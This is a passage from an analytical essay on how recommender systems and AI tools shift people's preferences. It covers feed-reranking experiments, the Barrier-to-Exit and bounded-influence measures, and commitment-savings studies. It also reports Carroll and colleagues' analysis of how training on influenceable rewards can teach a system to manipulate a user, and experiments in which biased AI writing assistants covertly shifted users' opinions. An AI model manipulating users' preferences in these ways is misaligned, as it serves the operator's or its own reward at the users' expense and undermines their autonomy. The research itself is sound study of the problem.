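Moods seem to recover fastest. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds on X, also measured emotions. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), another version of their paper, reports that people who saw fewer of these posts were about 5 points less angry while using the feed, and people who saw more were about 5 points angrier. After the experiment, neither group's emotions differed significantly from the comparison group's.

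Changes that people make to their own accounts can last longer. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who tried X's algorithm followed more conservative activists. As a result, their chronological feeds, which don't use the algorithm, would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, a difference of 9 percentage points. Turning the algorithm off therefore wouldn't have restored their old feeds. Users could do that by unfollowing the accounts, but they had chosen to follow them and might see no reason to stop.

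Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on for one group of people and off for another. The second group had already been using it before the study, and may have differed from the first in ways the researchers couldn't measure. So the lack of any detectable change in the second group's politics is consistent with the algorithm having a lasting effect, but doesn't prove it.

Leaving a platform is a more complete test, because it also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study in which people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 American election consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. Gauthier and colleagues mention a similar experiment during the 2020 election, in which leaving Facebook appeared to reduce support for Donald Trump, though the result missed the threshold the researchers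 had set in advance.

The 2018 result suggests that some of Facebook's influence on polarisation depends on people continuing to use it. But the study compared people who left with people who stayed, so it couldn't show whether those who left became as moderate as they would have been if they had never joined.

### How hard it is to change one's tastes

Users who want to stay on a platform but stop getting recommendations based on their old preferences have to signal to the recommender that those preferences have changed. Bogdana Rakova and Rumman Chowdhury proposed a measure of the effort this takes, called Barrier-to-Exit. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applied it to Amazon book ratings to test Zuboff's claim that companies try to make their customers more predictable.

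The measure starts with a score for each reader's interest in a category, such as thrillers:

score = Σ (relevance of the book to the category × the reader's rating)

If Maya gives 5 stars and 4 stars to two thrillers, and 4 stars to a memoir with a relevance of 0.5, her score for that period is 5 + 4 + 2 = 11. Her normal range is the average of her recent scores plus or minus two standard deviations. Her preferences count as changed when her score goes from above this range to below it. Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of her scores inside the range on the way down.

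Suppose her normal range is 4 to 8, ignoring that it moves over time. Her score rises to 9, then falls to 7, 6, 5 and 3. Her Barrier-to-Exit is 7 + 6 + 5 = 18. If her score had gone from 9 to 5 to 3, it would have been only 5. A higher total is meant to show that she had to give the system more signals before it could detect that she had lost interest.

Rystrøm began with about 51 million ratings that 15 million people made between 1998 and 2018. About 350,000 of these people had rated more than 20 books, and roughly 50,000 of those had changed their preferences by this definition. After adjusting for how many books people rated and for differences between readers and between categories, Rystrøm found that Barrier-to-Exit grew by about 1.8 percent a year, which compounds to about 43 percent over 20 years (1.018^20 ≈ 1.43).

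This is what we would expect if Amazon had made it harder for readers to change their tastes, but Rystrøm says it isn't a "smoking gun". The data include ratings but not browsing, unrated purchases or Amazon's recommendations, which probably depend more on purchases and browsing than on ratings. The data also include few observations from the early years, which makes the long-term trend less certain. And without a comparison group of readers who didn't see the recommendations, the increase could reflect a change in what people read or how they rate it.

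The choice of readers is an even bigger problem. Someone whose interest drops straight from above the range to below it has no Barrier-to-Exit value, because there are no scores in between. Neither does someone who keeps reading thrillers for twenty years because of the recommendations, since they never cross the lower limit. The measure therefore leaves out the easiest escapes and also the people who never escape, who matter most to Zuboff's argument.

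Even a perfect version would only help show whether people can undo the change on their own, not whether they want to. Rystrøm suggests testing recommenders with fake accounts, which would at least measure how quickly a feed responds when a user's behaviour changes. An auditor could have an account watch crime dramas for a month, switch it to documentaries and count the days until the recommendations reflect the switch.

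### Capping changes that may not reverse

If a company can't promise to reverse a change, it could limit the size of the change instead. This is the purpose of Kanwal and Tran's "bounded influence", which compares a person's preferences under the company's policy, π (pi), with what they would be under a baseline policy, π₀. In simplified notation, the gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(average θ(t) under π, average θ(t) under π₀)

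where θ (theta) is the person's preferences and d measures the distance between the two averages. There are two limits:

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

The first limits the gap at any one time, and the second limits the total of the gaps over the whole period.

Suppose Maya's rating of crime dramas would stay at 4 under the baseline. The designers set δ at 2 points and B at 10, and measure the gap monthly. A service raises her rating by half a point a month until it reaches 6, and then keeps it there. The gaps over the first seven months are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which add up to 11. The total therefore exceeds B in the seventh month, even though no single gap exceeds δ.

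This rule favours influence that wears off, because the total keeps growing for as long as a gap lasts. A shift of 2 points that halves every month would never use more than 4 points of the budget, while a shift of half a point that never fades would use up all 10 in twenty months. The result also depends on when the designers stop counting, so a company could make a small permanent change look acceptable by choosing a short period.

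The formula has two weaknesses that designers could fix. First, δ limits only the distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. A service could therefore move Maya the full 2 points overnight. To limit speed, designers would have to cap how much the gap grows from one month to the next. Second, the formula compares averages, so the gap would be zero if a policy were equally likely to raise Maya's rating by 3 points or lower it by 3. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would reveal the change.

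### Compared with what?

Choosing the baseline is much harder. Suppose Maya's rating of crime dramas rises from 4 to 7 over a year, and the designers allow a gap of 2.

| Baseline | Her rating under the baseline | Gap | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the start | 4 | 3 | No |
| Random recommendations | 5 | 2 | Yes, just |
| Recommendations from friends | 6.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| The company's previous recommender | 7 | 0 | Yes |

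The same change in the same person can count as a violation or as no influence at all, depending on the baseline. The person's original tastes are the simplest baseline, but using them counts every change against the service, including changes that would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations for their "safe shifts" as a substitute for a baseline they couldn't measure, which was how people's tastes would develop if they could see and consider everything available and had full control over the process. Random recommendations take the decision away from the company's software, but they still influence people, and few viewers would choose a year of them.

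A company's previous recommender is the most convenient baseline, but probably the worst. If each new version moves people 1 point from where the last version would have left them, every version stays within a limit of 2 points. After five versions, though, people could be 5 points from where they would have been without any of them. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline in advance, or by requiring the company to keep a random group of users on a plain feed. Comparing that group with other users would show how far the recommender moves people on average, but not what Maya would have come to like without it.

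Another approach avoids deciding which preferences count. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule from another paper by Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences in the model. Doing nothing always passes this test, but very few other policies may pass it. Music lessons would fail if even one of the pupil's possible sets of preferences made them a waste of time.

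Kanwal and Tran also propose that a system should keep people's future options open when it is unsure what they want. This would prevent some irreversible losses, such as a missed deadline. But they add that looking at people's outward options isn't enough, because a system can also narrow what people believe and want. Ben, for example, still has all four films, but he chooses the same one four evenings out of five.

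## Mutual gain: better off by whose standard?

We can't apply the mutual-gain test to Ben until we decide whether to judge by his present tastes or his old ones. He enjoys the crime film he now watches four evenings out of five, and the service presumably earns more from a viewer it can predict, so both have gained by his present tastes. But if we use his old tastes, he is missing out on the documentaries and comedies he used to choose on half his evenings.

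Restrictions on options raise this problem less often, because the person's preferences usually stay the same and we can use them to judge both outcomes. The traffic law that keeps cars to one side of the road passes the test easily, because drivers want to get home safely before and after the law takes effect.

### An account that savers can't empty

Some people choose to restrict their own options. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines. They designed a savings account called SEED, whose owners couldn't withdraw money until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. The bank made exceptions only for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area. SEED paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary account, so customers got no financial reward for accepting the restriction.

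The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former customers, whom they had randomly divided into three groups. Marketers visited one group to encourage saving and offer SEED. They made similar visits to a second group without offering SEED, and did not visit the control group. Of the 710 people offered SEED, 202 (28.4 percent) opened an account. Women who were impatient about money now but patient about money later were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one than other women, as we would expect if they wanted protection from their own impatience.

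After a year, savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the SEED group than in the control group, a difference equal to about 81 percent of starting savings. The SEED group's average includes people who turned the account down. The bank gained deposits and was preparing to offer SEED at other branches.

By then 110 of the accounts with a date had matured, and 109 of their owners chose to leave the money in SEED. This suggests they were still glad of the restriction. But half of all SEED accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, so some owners may not have bothered to collect it.

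The benefit to savers is less certain than the 81 percent increase in savings might suggest. On average, the SEED group didn't save detectably more than the group that received only a visit, although its members were 6.4 percentage points more likely to increase their savings by over a fifth. Ashraf and colleagues call the effect on welfare "ambiguous", because people may need the money they have locked away. Their follow-up, *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (2006), found no sign that people had moved the money from other savings or borrowed more. After two and a half years, however, the increase had shrunk to 33 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Married women in the SEED group also gained more say in household decisions, but their husbands may not have considered this an improvement.

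Even a restriction that a person chooses can go against what that person wants at another time. Suppose Rosa can spend some money on a party, which is worth 10 to her, or save it for a school fee due a month later, which is worth 12. She gives anything in the future 70 percent of the weight she gives the present. Weeks beforehand, the party counts for 7 and the fee for 8.4, so she wants to save. On the day, the party counts for 10 and the fee still counts for 8.4, so she wants to spend.

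*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes two criteria that economists commonly use in such cases. Under the Pareto criterion, a change is an improvement only if at least one of the person's successive selves prefers it and none objects. Rosa wants to spend on the day of the party, so the locked account isn't an improvement under this criterion. Long-run utility gives the present no extra weight, so saving scores higher than spending, 12 to 10. This second criterion seems reasonable here, because the bank didn't create Rosa's impatience or her wish to resist it.

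### A commitment that backfired

People can also choose a restriction that makes them worse off by their own standards. John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, worked with another Philippine bank and 913 people in low-income areas. All received a personal savings plan and a free ordinary account. Half could also open an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty for missed ones. They chose the size of the penalty, which went to charity.

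Offering this account raised savings by 585 pesos (about $14) compared with the control group, about four times the effect of an account like SEED, which John offered to another group. But only 27 percent of people signed up for regular deposits, and 55 percent of those who did broke the agreement and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. Average savings rose even though most customers who opened the account lost money on it, so we have to look at individuals as well as averages to find out whether everyone gained.

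Bad luck probably doesn't explain the failures, because almost everyone either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. Illnesses and lost jobs would have interrupted people at various stages. John thinks many customers underestimated how strong a commitment they needed, since 80 percent had chosen the smallest penalty allowed. That penalty was too small to make them save but large enough to hurt when they didn't.

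Savers in the SEED-like account faced a different danger. About 45 percent had agreed to leave their money in until they reached a target amount, but 79 percent of all account holders never made another deposit after the first. Someone who agreed to a target amount and then stopped depositing couldn't withdraw the opening deposit, and the bank's fees for inactive accounts would eventually use it up. The bank might gain a little from such a customer, but the customer would clearly lose.

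### Two films and two sets of values

A video platform offers two films, A and D. Omar values A at 10 and D at 4. The platform earns 2 when he watches A and 6 when he watches D, perhaps because it owns D and pays a fee to show A. If the platform does nothing, he watches A. It could get him to watch D by removing A, or by changing his preferences so that he values A at 5 and D at 12.

| What the platform does | Omar watches | Platform's gain | Omar's gain by his old values | Omar's gain by his new values |
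|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | 0 | 0 | No new values |
| Removes A | D | 4 | −6 | No new values |
| Changes his values | D | 4 | −6 | 7 |

Removing A fails the mutual-gain test because the platform gains 4 and Omar loses 6. The platform couldn't fix this by paying him, since it would have to pay at least 6, which is more than it gains. If it earned 10 from D instead of 6, it would gain 8 by removing A. It could then pay Omar 7, leaving each better off by 1.

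If the platform changes Omar's values, he watches the same film and the platform earns the same amount. He still loses 6 by his old values, but he gains 7 by his new ones, because D is now worth 12 to him and the film he would otherwise have watched is worth only 5. Compensation is also harder to work out, because Omar might ask for 6 if he understood the plan in advance, but afterwards he would see nothing to compensate.

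We could also compare how much he values each evening at the time. His evening is worth 10 to him without the influence and 12 with it, a gain of 2. But this assumes that a 12 means the same after the change as before it. The platform may only have led him to give higher ratings.

### Which values should count

Omar's old values have the advantage that the platform didn't produce them. But if we always judged by them, nobody could count as better off for coming to love something they once disliked. His new values belong to the person who has to live with the result, but the platform could pass any test based on them by changing him thoroughly enough. Requiring that he be better off by both sets of values avoids relying on either alone, but it also means that failing by either one is enough to rule out a gain.

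Economists usually avoid this choice by treating preferences as fixed. By the first welfare theorem, a competitive market under certain conditions reaches an outcome that nobody can improve on without harming someone else. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that the theorem takes people's preferences as given. If the platform changes what Omar wants, a market may satisfy his new preference perfectly, but the theorem doesn't establish whether he gained from the change. Perrier argues that satisfying a preference someone else induced isn't equivalent to satisfying one a person formed independently. Perrier's version of the theorem holds if such influence is priced, regulated or held fixed.

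*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) uses the term "manipulation externality" for the effect on a person's welfare when someone strategically changes how that person's preferences form. To compare welfare in such cases, economists need what the paper calls a "welfare selector", a rule that specifies which of the person's preference rankings counts in each situation. The term usefully names the missing step, but someone still has to choose the rule.

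On an objective account of well-being, the films' value to Omar depends on what they do for him, whatever he thinks of them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who assess how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be. The paper contrasts satisfying an induced preference with the flourishing that comes from informed commitments people endorse on reflection and can revise. On this view, it would matter whether Omar knew how the platform had influenced him and could still change his mind.

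The objective approach explains why a contented slave may be badly off, but it allows others to overrule people about their own lives. It also helps much less with films than with slavery, because it may give no reason to prefer either film unless D teaches Omar something, harms him or keeps him up too late.

Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to promote well-being, in which they include both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences. They also want to limit conflict between a person's different kinds of preference, such as when someone works longer hours to support their family and hardly sees them. That aim would count against a system that encouraged the overwork. But a system could also reduce the conflict by making the person care less about their family, so limiting conflict doesn't settle which preferences should count.

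### How training chooses a standard

People who train AI systems may choose among these standards without realising it. They often use a mathematical model called a Markov decision process, in which a system takes actions that change the state of the world and earn rewards. The function that assigns the rewards stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change, in what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

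(s, θ, a) → (s′, θ′), with reward R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the system's action, and θ (theta) is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The states at the next step are s′ and θ′. The action can change θ, and the reward for the same action depends on which θ we use to judge it.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate each round at −100. One round turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further round at 100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories for ten rounds, and doing nothing counts as 0.

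| Which values judge every round | Total for ten rounds | Better choice | Roughly similar training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's values at the start | −1,000 | Do nothing | Learning what a user wants, then optimising for that |
| Bob's values in each round | 800 | Show them | Recommenders that maximise engagement over time |
| Bob's values at the end | 1,000 | Show them | Chatbots trained on people's ratings of their responses |

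Matching each standard to the training methods requires some simplifications, but the table shows how a system could learn to manipulate Bob without anyone rewarding manipulation as such. Under the standard in the middle row, influencing him gives a total that is 100 lower than leaving him alone after one round, equal after two and higher from the third. A system that looked only one round ahead would leave him alone, but shortsightedness isn't always safe. Carroll and colleagues also describe clickbait that users enjoy immediately but that makes them distrust later recommendations, which a shortsighted system would ignore.

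Using Bob's original values protects him only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him that way, even if he later changed his mind. Using original values can also lead a system to change someone in ways they won't like. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

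We can't judge from the numbers alone whether influence is legitimate. The same −100 and 100 could apply to someone who dreads exercise and comes to love it, and many people would then want the system to help. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story this way can reverse our intuitions without changing the mathematics.

### A veto for every set of values

A more cautious alternative is the rule, mentioned earlier, that a policy must do at least as well as inaction under every set of preferences in the model. Carroll and colleagues call such a policy π (pi) "unambiguously desirable" and write the condition as

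EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

where EU_θ is the total reward we would expect if we judged every step by θ. If several policies pass, the designers then choose one that no other passing policy beats, meaning that none does better by one set of values without doing worse by another.

Changing Omar's values fails this test because he loses 6, judged by his old values. It would pass only if he had valued D at 10 or more from the start, in which case he would have needed little persuading. Showing Bob conspiracy theories also fails. In both cases, the test rules out a change that the person would have rejected.

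As with the music lessons, the drawback is that the rule may allow only inaction. Suppose a service could teach Bob how to check sources. He would welcome this now, but the conspiracy theorist he could become might hate it. The rule would reject the lessons even if nobody planned to show him a conspiracy theory, because it counts every state of mind that some policy could produce. It can therefore block help that Bob wants now because of values he might hold only if he were manipulated.

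We could ignore those values, but we would first have to decide which influences are manipulative, and the rule was attractive mainly because it avoided that decision. Designers must also define inaction, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each can either encourage undesirable influence or make a system too cautious. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without solving this problem.

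### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", and this standard faces the same difficulty. Sunstein (2017) argues in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that the standard works well in many cases. A man with heart disease wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends reminders. A smoker who wants to quit sees graphic warnings on cigarette packets and quits. Both people wanted the result beforehand and are glad of it afterwards, so it doesn't matter when we ask them.

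The economist Robert Sugden doubted that many people would admit to self-control problems like the smoker's. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70 percent said they had such a problem. But people who admit to a problem may not want a particular nudge, and John's savers show that people can want help and still choose the wrong kind.

The criterion gives no single answer when the nudge creates the preference. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary's health insurance starts on a cheap plan with limited cover, and she is happy with it. She would have been just as happy if it had started on an expensive plan with better cover, so the designer can't use her approval to choose between them. Sunstein thinks the criterion still narrows the choice, because it can rule out a plan she would dislike.

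Mary had no earlier preference between the plans, so neither default goes against what she wanted. Omar did have an earlier preference, and the criterion gives opposite results depending on when we ask him. Sunstein recognizes the danger of relying only on later approval, and cites the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero comes to love Big Brother.

Sunstein suggests choosing between defaults by studying people's welfare directly or by finding out what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves. The insurer could give a random group of new customers clear information and no default. If 80 percent chose the better cover, that would be a good reason to make it the default. The method would be less reliable if the insurer had already advertised one of the plans for years.

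Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the problem to transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent. People may be happy with their lives whichever choice they make, so their own judgments don't favour either choice. Paul and Sunstein think comparing welfare directly may resolve this, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives are comparable.

### Whether creating a preference can benefit anyone

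Omar's gain of 7 depends on a preference the platform gave him. The philosopher Christoph Fehige defends what he calls antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference is no better than no preference, and that only frustrated preferences make things worse. On this view, if someone makes you want a red hat and then gives you one, you are no better off than before you wanted it.

The platform then can't claim to have benefited Omar by making him want D. But antifrustrationism doesn't show that he lost anything either, because once his old preference is gone, he has no frustrated wish to watch A. Removing A would be worse for him, because he would still want it. On this view alone, changing preferences is therefore less objectionable than restricting options. Berlin's prisoner could even be better off if he stopped wanting to leave his cell.

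To explain what is wrong with changing Omar, we have to add that his original preferences still count after he loses them. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines someone devoted to their spouse, their friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace these attachments with desires for things like mindless work and television, and would make the person's life more satisfying overall. The person might still refuse it because they feel that the new satisfactions can't make up for abandoning everything they care about. If so, forcing them to take the pill would be bad for them, even though they would be more satisfied afterwards.

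This explanation works best for people with strong attachments. A child who learns to love music seems to benefit, even if music satisfies no wish the child already had. A defender of Fehige could reply that the child already wanted to enjoy things, or that music will prevent boredom later. Those replies cover many cases, but they make the benefit of loving music depend entirely on other wishes, which few musicians would accept.

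### The case for changing preferences on purpose

*Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law* (Porat, 2021) argues that governments should sometimes improve welfare by changing people's preferences instead of satisfying existing ones. In Porat's main example, the people of a country love sweet, unhealthy food. If the state changed their tastes, they could enjoy their meals as much as before and be healthier. The country could also spend less on sweets and more on other things people want.

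Suppose Lena gets 8 units of pleasure from cake and 4 from fruit, but cake also does 3 units of harm to her health. Cake is worth 5 to her overall, so she eats cake. A campaign then raises her pleasure from fruit to 7 and lowers her pleasure from cake to 4, and she switches to fruit. She gains 6 by her new tastes, which value fruit at 7 and cake at 1, but loses 1 by her old tastes, which valued fruit at 4 and cake at 5.

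Like Omar, Lena is better off by her new tastes and worse off by her old ones. But her loss by the old ones is much smaller, because she cared about her health all along and the 3 units of better health therefore count by either standard. If the savings on sweets also gave her something worth 2 by both her old and her new tastes, she would be better off by both. Porat's case is therefore strongest when most of the benefit comes from things people valued before anyone tried to change them.

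Porat considers several objections. People may have a right to form their own preferences even if this makes them worse off, and a state that corrects their tastes may treat them like children. Officials could also abuse the power to change preferences. For example, a fast-food company might lobby them to promote a taste for its products.

Porat replies that laws and public spending already shape what people want, so it would be better to do this openly, where voters and courts can examine it. But as Porat acknowledges, some influence being unavoidable doesn't justify adding more on purpose. Porat also accepts that few people would want the state to change anyone's sexual orientation, even if nobody ended up worse off. If most people are right not to want this, a gain in welfare isn't always enough to justify changing a preference.

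The danger of abuse is greater when the influencer profits from the new preference, as Omar's platform does. A health ministry could defend its campaign by showing that people like Lena had fewer heart attacks, which they would have wanted whether or not they liked cake. The platform's only defense would be that Omar now prefers D.

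## Which route affected people are less likely to notice

People seem less likely to notice a change in their preferences than a restriction on their options. If the platform removed film A, Omar would probably notice, because he would look for it and not find it. If it changed his values instead, he would pick D, enjoy it and have no reason to look for A. A missing option usually leaves evidence outside the person, such as a gap in the catalogue or a friend who can still watch the film. A change of preference also affects how the person would judge such evidence.

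Omar might remember that he used to love A. But tastes change for many reasons, so he can't tell from memory whether the platform was responsible. He would need to know what he would like now if the platform had not intervened.

The argument relies on the weak assumption that people know what their options were. Omar can miss A only because he has seen it or heard of it.

### Influence that depends on secrecy

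Colburn calls an influence covert if it explains a preference only while the person doesn't know about it. In an example Colburn takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. In the interval, people want ice cream and assume this is because ice cream is nice. Suppose the manager then tells them about the frames. Some may decide they would like an ice cream anyway, and their own reasons now explain the preference. Others may reject the desire and feel it only as an unwanted craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold.

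Crisp's more ordinary example is an invented cosmetics brand, Pongo Peach, whose advertisements appeal to an unconscious desire for adventure. A customer says she buys it to look good. Advertisements that openly told adventurous people to use this brand would sound ridiculous and probably fail.

Covert influence is narrower than unconscious influence. Colburn, who defines autonomy as deciding for yourself what is valuable and living accordingly, doesn't count hunger as a threat to it, because whatever makes you hungry would still explain your hunger if you found out about it. When a harpist says she practises because playing well is worthwhile, an observer would usually give the same reason. But an observer explaining why someone joined a cult after being brainwashed would ignore what the convert says about seeing the light.

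This is how Colburn separates Elster's fox from the injured runner who takes up swimming. The fox couldn't keep believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach. The runner knows exactly why swimming has become attractive, and the plan still works. Colburn also mentions a mixed case, in which someone who has failed to change their own tastes hires an expert in covert persuasion to do it. This person knows they chose to be persuaded, even though the expert's methods are secret. If Ben had asked the service to make him fonder of crime films, his new taste would be more like the runner's, even if he never learned which promotions had worked.

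Colburn is writing about preferences, but we can divide restrictions on options in the same way.

| | Works even if the person knows about it | Works only while the person doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing options | A lock, a ban or a tax | Leaving a documentary out of the search results |
| Narrowing preferences | Music lessons | Flashing ice cream during a film |

Whether people notice an influence depends on the technique as well as on whether it works through their options or their preferences. Some techniques work even when people know about them. A lock holds a prisoner who knows it is there, and a music teacher can explain what the lessons are for without making them less effective. But hiding a documentary stops working on Ana as soon as a friend tells her where to find it. People can also know about an influence without noticing its effect on them.

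### A writing assistant with an opinion

The most direct evidence that people overlook changes in their own attitudes comes from experiments with AI writing assistants. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes one in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. They were also significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

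Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments with 2,582 participants in total, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could insert them by pressing tab. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

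Afterwards, people who had used the assistant were almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who had written alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent of assistant users who hadn't accepted any suggestions. Reading the list had a smaller effect than using the assistant, so the information in the arguments can't explain the whole shift, unless people skimmed the list and paid more attention to suggestions that appeared in the middle of their own sentences.

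The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could measure how far each person's opinion moved. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant, which now used GPT-4, again moved towards its position, while the opinions of people who wrote without it didn't shift.

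Most participants completely disagreed that the assistant had affected their thinking or their arguments. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". This figure is harder to interpret, because someone who already opposed the death penalty might find arguments against it reasonable without having been influenced.

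Even so, many of them may have been right. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved by one point and the rest didn't move. If everyone then denied being influenced, half would be correct. The experiments show that people as a group underestimated the assistant's effect, but not which individuals were mistaken.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither group shifted less. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would need to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work. The *AI Watchdog* experiment, in which people planned a trip with a manipulative AI, gives this idea some support, because warnings at the moment of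 manipulation reduced its effect and explanations beforehand didn't.

The researchers don't know why writing with the assistant changed people's attitudes. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it. Or the assistant's arguments may have been easier to remember when they took the survey. If so, their values might not have changed, and the effect could disappear once the arguments were no longer fresh in their minds. The experiments measured only short-term effects.

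They also measured attitudes rather than predictability. As with the drugstore cue, a shift in a group's opinions makes its members easier to predict only if it moves the group further from an even split, and it can make them harder to predict.

### Choosing among someone else's ideas

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) help explain why people don't feel influenced. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant. In each interview, they replayed the writing session and asked what the person was thinking when each suggestion appeared.

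Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before writers knew what they wanted to say. The writers then began deciding whether they agreed with the assistant's points instead of thinking of their own. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

Writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. But as Bhat and colleagues point out, they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them. In this respect the assistant restricts options as well as influencing attitudes. Suppose a writer could have thought of ten arguments, but the assistant quickly supplies three from one side. The writer can reject all three and still never think of the other seven. Those seven are still available, but they are less likely to come to mind, and the writer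 has no list that would show they are missing.

People who disagreed with the assistant were more likely to notice its bias. One writer with a low opinion of social media found the assistant's positive suggestions "skewed in its agenda". The suggestions still had some effect on this writer and another, who both argued against them. Someone who knew what the assistant had suggested might have predicted what these two would write about, but not which side they would take.

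Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch's experiment. People with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, which fits the idea that they spent much of their time judging suggestions. They also covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone. The narrower range is more relevant to predictability than the attitude results are, although the researchers didn't test how well anyone could predict what an essay would say.

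The more often the assistant suggested a topic, the more people wrote about it, even in the parts they composed themselves. Some of this correlation probably arises because the software bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. Comparing the two assistants gives better evidence that the suggestions influenced the writers. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the positive one wrote more about keeping in touch with others.

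People sometimes accept a distortion after learning about it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political issues and then edit AI versions until those reflected their opinions. The writers changed only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and preferred the AI version to their own 63 percent of the time. Readers who didn't know which version they were reading judged the writers' opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, when they read the AI paragraphs. Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to have this effect.

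In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a notice about such distortions, for example that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. They were about as likely to edit the AI paragraphs, and to prefer them, as writers who saw no notice. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why people accept the distortions. People may also have believed the notice about AI in general but thought the paragraph in front of them was fine. The study examined how opinions come across to readers, so it doesn't show that the writers' opinions became more extreme.

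### Answers people never gave

In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly replace what a person chose with something they rejected, then ask them to explain their choice. In the first experiment, published in 2005, participants chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. When the experimenter handed them the other photograph, they objected only 13 percent of the time.

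*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this with political views during the 2010 Swedish election. Participants gave their views on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly covered the answers with a set that favoured the other side. When asked to explain the altered answers, these people corrected only 22 percent of them. The experimenter then added up the scores, and 92 percent of participants accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp. People who said they were politically engaged were no better at spotting the changes.

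Hall and colleagues report that 48 percent of the group were willing to consider switching coalitions, including 12 percent who were undecided both before and after the experiment. About 35 percent changed their position, with 10 percent switching sides, 19 percent becoming undecided and 6 percent making up their minds.

Those participants learned about the trick straight away, so the experiment couldn't show whether their new views would last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues waited a week before telling people. In their first experiment, 140 people rated 12 political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. The researchers asked about the same issues a few minutes later and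 again after a week.

| Original answer | Now on the other side, minutes later | Now on the other side, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |

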